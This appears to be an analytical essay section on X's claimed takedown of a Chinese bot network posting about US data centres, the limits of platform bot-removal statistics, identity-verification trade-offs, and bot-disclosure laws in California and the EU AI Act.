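On 27 August 2026 X said its safety team had investigated suspected Chinese accounts and identified a "bot farm" of about 200,000. Of these, 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, including cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich while households paid for the electricity. Walker (2026) noted in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that X's owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

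To support the count in its announcement, X has to show that the accounts are false and belong together, and to attribute them to China, it has to show who runs them. DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a platform's technical data may give good reason to think a network operates from China without establishing who runs it or whether the government directs it. DiResta formerly analysed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, often using data that Twitter had released. This time X named no operator and released no list of accounts.

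It is also unclear what X did with these 200,000 accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported suspensions, but the sentence it quotes from X describes only the company's general practice of suspending accounts that break its authenticity policy.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who had earlier studied the network of language-model accounts that replied to people about politics and sport, looked for the data-centre posts by searching Clemson's copies of posts from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag shown in X's screenshots. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that the hashtag led to 90 posts, all from January, and that Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had apparently suspended them after two or three posts each, seven months before the announcement.

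Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts. That is slightly too strong, because people can read a post without liking or sharing it, and a search for one hashtag may not find all 200 accounts. Linvill's evidence about the audience is still better than anything X published.

The attribution has some independent support. In June OpenAI had described operators who used ChatGPT to produce similar material, and had linked them to a Chinese government contractor, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). DiResta thinks X may have found part of the same network, which appears to be the group that also asked ChatGPT for insults against the dissident Li Ying. However, the resemblance concerns the data-centre posts, which came from 0.1 per cent of the accounts. Nobody outside X knows what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

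DiResta complains that politicians were already inflating 200 accounts to 200,000 and claiming that these had manufactured the opposition to data centres. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that month, 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Dismissing these people as Chinese bots is much like calling an opponent on Twitter a bot, but on a larger scale.

### Why a total can't reveal the errors

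Suppose X removes R accounts, F of them belong to people whom it has mistaken for bots, and M bots stay up. Then

precision = (R − F) / R and recall = (R − F) / (R − F + M).

The July announcement gave R (42,000) but not F or M. It is consistent with an F of 420, which would mean X was right 99 per cent of the time, or an F of 8,400, which would mean X was right 80 per cent of the time and suspended thousands of people. A rising total also doesn't mean that a platform is getting better at detecting bots, because removals also rise when there are more bots or when the platform lowers its cut-off.

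Appeals provide a little information about F. During the July removals, one user posted about receiving a spam notice, asking for a review and getting the account back about 12 hours later. But some people who lose an account never appeal. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that platforms hide suspected bots' posts instead of suspending the accounts, so that investigators can keep watching the bots' followers. Under that policy, someone whose posts X had wrongly hidden might not notice, and so would not appeal.

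Estimating F properly would require checking a random sample of the removed accounts. If reviewers found 10 people among 500 removed accounts, the best estimate for all 42,000 would be about 840. The other error, M, is harder to estimate because the missed bots are scattered among millions of real users. The TBTrackerX team avoided this problem by first collecting bots independently of X, then counting how many of them X removed.

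X makes it hard for others to do the same, because its developer terms require written permission to publish research that uses its API to measure or identify rule-breaking. X directs researchers who seek data under the EU's Digital Services Act to a separate contact. But collecting data on a small budget became possible in February 2026, when X began to let small users pay for what they use. Before that, they had to choose between plans at $200 and $5,000, according to Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*.

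### What X can see

X has much more to go on than outsiders do:

| Evidence | X | A researcher | A reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and profiles | All of them | Those they can pay for | One account at a time |
| Internet addresses, logins and devices | Yes | No | No |
| How the account signed up | Yes | No | No |
| Complaints about the account | Yes | No | Only their own |
| Posts by suspended accounts | Yes | If somebody saved them | Rarely |
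| Matching accounts on other sites | Only if others share them | Yes | With some effort |

X can see if fifty accounts with different names, photographs and writing styles log in from the same device every morning, which is invisible to a reader who gets one reply from each. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that platforms also look for temporary email addresses at sign-up and for inconsistent technical details that reveal a scripted browser. The team didn't test detectors based on graph neural networks, partly because outsiders seldom have the data about connections that such detectors need.

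These signals are strong evidence that accounts belong together, but they can mislead. A whole newsroom can share one internet address, and a family can share a tablet. Operators of false accounts often use a VPN, a service that hides their location, but so do people in countries that block X. The signals also don't show whether a person or a program is writing. Three hundred paid operators with their own phones, like those in the Chinese official's reports to ChatGPT, would look a lot like 300 ordinary users.

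Researchers have the advantage of seeing several sites at once. DiResta recalls that the Stanford team found dozens of accounts on X that Meta had already exposed, including 81 linked to China. X could have found them without a detector if it had followed up on Meta's findings.

A reader has less data than X or a researcher but knows some things they don't. The target of an insult may recognise a private nickname or a phrase that a former partner often used. No classifier would detect this, and it can matter more to the target than whether the account is automated.

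### Identity checks

Douceur's result on sybils holds only where no trusted authority vouches for identities, so an obvious remedy is to set one up. A platform could require a phone number, a payment or a passport from every new user. According to Social Media Today, Musk has suggested charging all users but has hesitated to do so.

The weaker checks mainly make accounts more expensive. Akhtar and colleagues recommend stricter multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone. The code proves that somebody controls a phone, but an operator can buy phone numbers in bulk. Requiring payment might deter more operators. Only 0.5 per cent of the malicious accounts in the trap had X's verification badge, compared with 10.9 per cent of the benign ones. But half of the malicious accounts were less than three months old, and scammers have little reason to spend money on accounts they expect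 to lose. Someone determined to torment one person, however, may be willing to pay a few dollars.

A passport check would make it much harder to open a thousand accounts, but it would show only who opened each account, not who writes the posts. The owner could connect a chatbot the next day or rent the account to somebody else. A state that employs people to harass dissidents can also supply them with passports.

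Requiring users to identify themselves to the platform puts those with good reasons to hide their names at risk. The Chinese authorities already know who Hui Bo and Li Ying are, but presumably not many of the people who send Li information from inside China. Someone who has left a violent partner may also need an account that the partner can't trace. The platform could show other users only a pseudonym, which would hide these people's names from other users, including their harassers, but not from a hacker who steals the records, an employee who looks them up or a government that demands them.

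A less intrusive design would have an outside body give each person a digital token proving that one human is behind an account without revealing who. Limiting each person to one token per site would address Douceur's problem fairly directly. But people could still sell or lend their tokens, and those without the necessary papers might not get one. Everyone would also have to trust the issuer not to keep a list.

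Optional checks avoid some of these drawbacks. If X let a journalist hide replies from unverified accounts for a week, the journalist would see fewer replies during a pile-on, and nobody would lose an account. The filter would also hide replies from anonymous supporters, but only from that journalist and only for that week.

### Laws that require a bot to disclose itself

Since March 2020, Twitter has required developers to label automated accounts and name their operators (Engadget, *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots*, 2020). California and the European Union also have laws requiring disclosure, but the requirements differ.

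| Rule | Who has the duty | When it applies | Covers a hidden bot that only sends insults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019 | Whoever uses the bot | When the bot deceives people to sell something or influence a vote | No |
| Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2026 | The provider of the AI system | When the system is meant to interact directly with people | Probably, if it uses AI |
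| X's developer rules | The operator of the account | Whenever the account is automated | Yes |

SB 1001 makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the bot's user is also trying to deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable.

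Most of the accounts in this section fall outside the two purposes. The law covers a bot that sells pirated television, but it may not cover one that poses as MetaMask's support staff, because stealing from a wallet, though a crime anyway, isn't obviously a sale. The posts about data centres concerned policy, and no one has shown that they were aimed at a particular vote. The law also doesn't cover abuse that serves neither purpose.

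The law also defines a bot as an account on which all or substantially all of the activity is not the result of a person, so an operator who writes a fair share of the posts by hand might escape it. The law applies only to sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States in most months of the year, and it does not require those sites to find bots.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, without limiting them to listed purposes. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design these systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider of an abusive reply bot would probably be whoever built it around a language model, rather than the company that made the model. The Act also applies to providers outside the Union if people inside it use the system's output.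 For a large company, the fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition leaves out programs that just follow rules written by people. A bot that answers every mention of "vaccine" with the same stock insult would probably not qualify. California's definition would include that bot because it is based on automation rather than AI, but the state's law doesn't cover the insult. The crudest abusive bots can therefore fall outside both laws.

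Article 50 also requires anyone who uses an AI system to generate or alter text to disclose that they did so if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty might cover posts about electricity prices, but hardly an insult sent to one person.

Enforcement is the main weakness of both disclosure laws. A regulator has to find the operator before it can fine anyone, and nobody has established who ran the accounts that attacked ProPublica in 2017. An operator willing to send death threats is also unlikely to label the account. If one did, the operator would comply with both laws, and the target would have to rely on the laws against threats and harassment.
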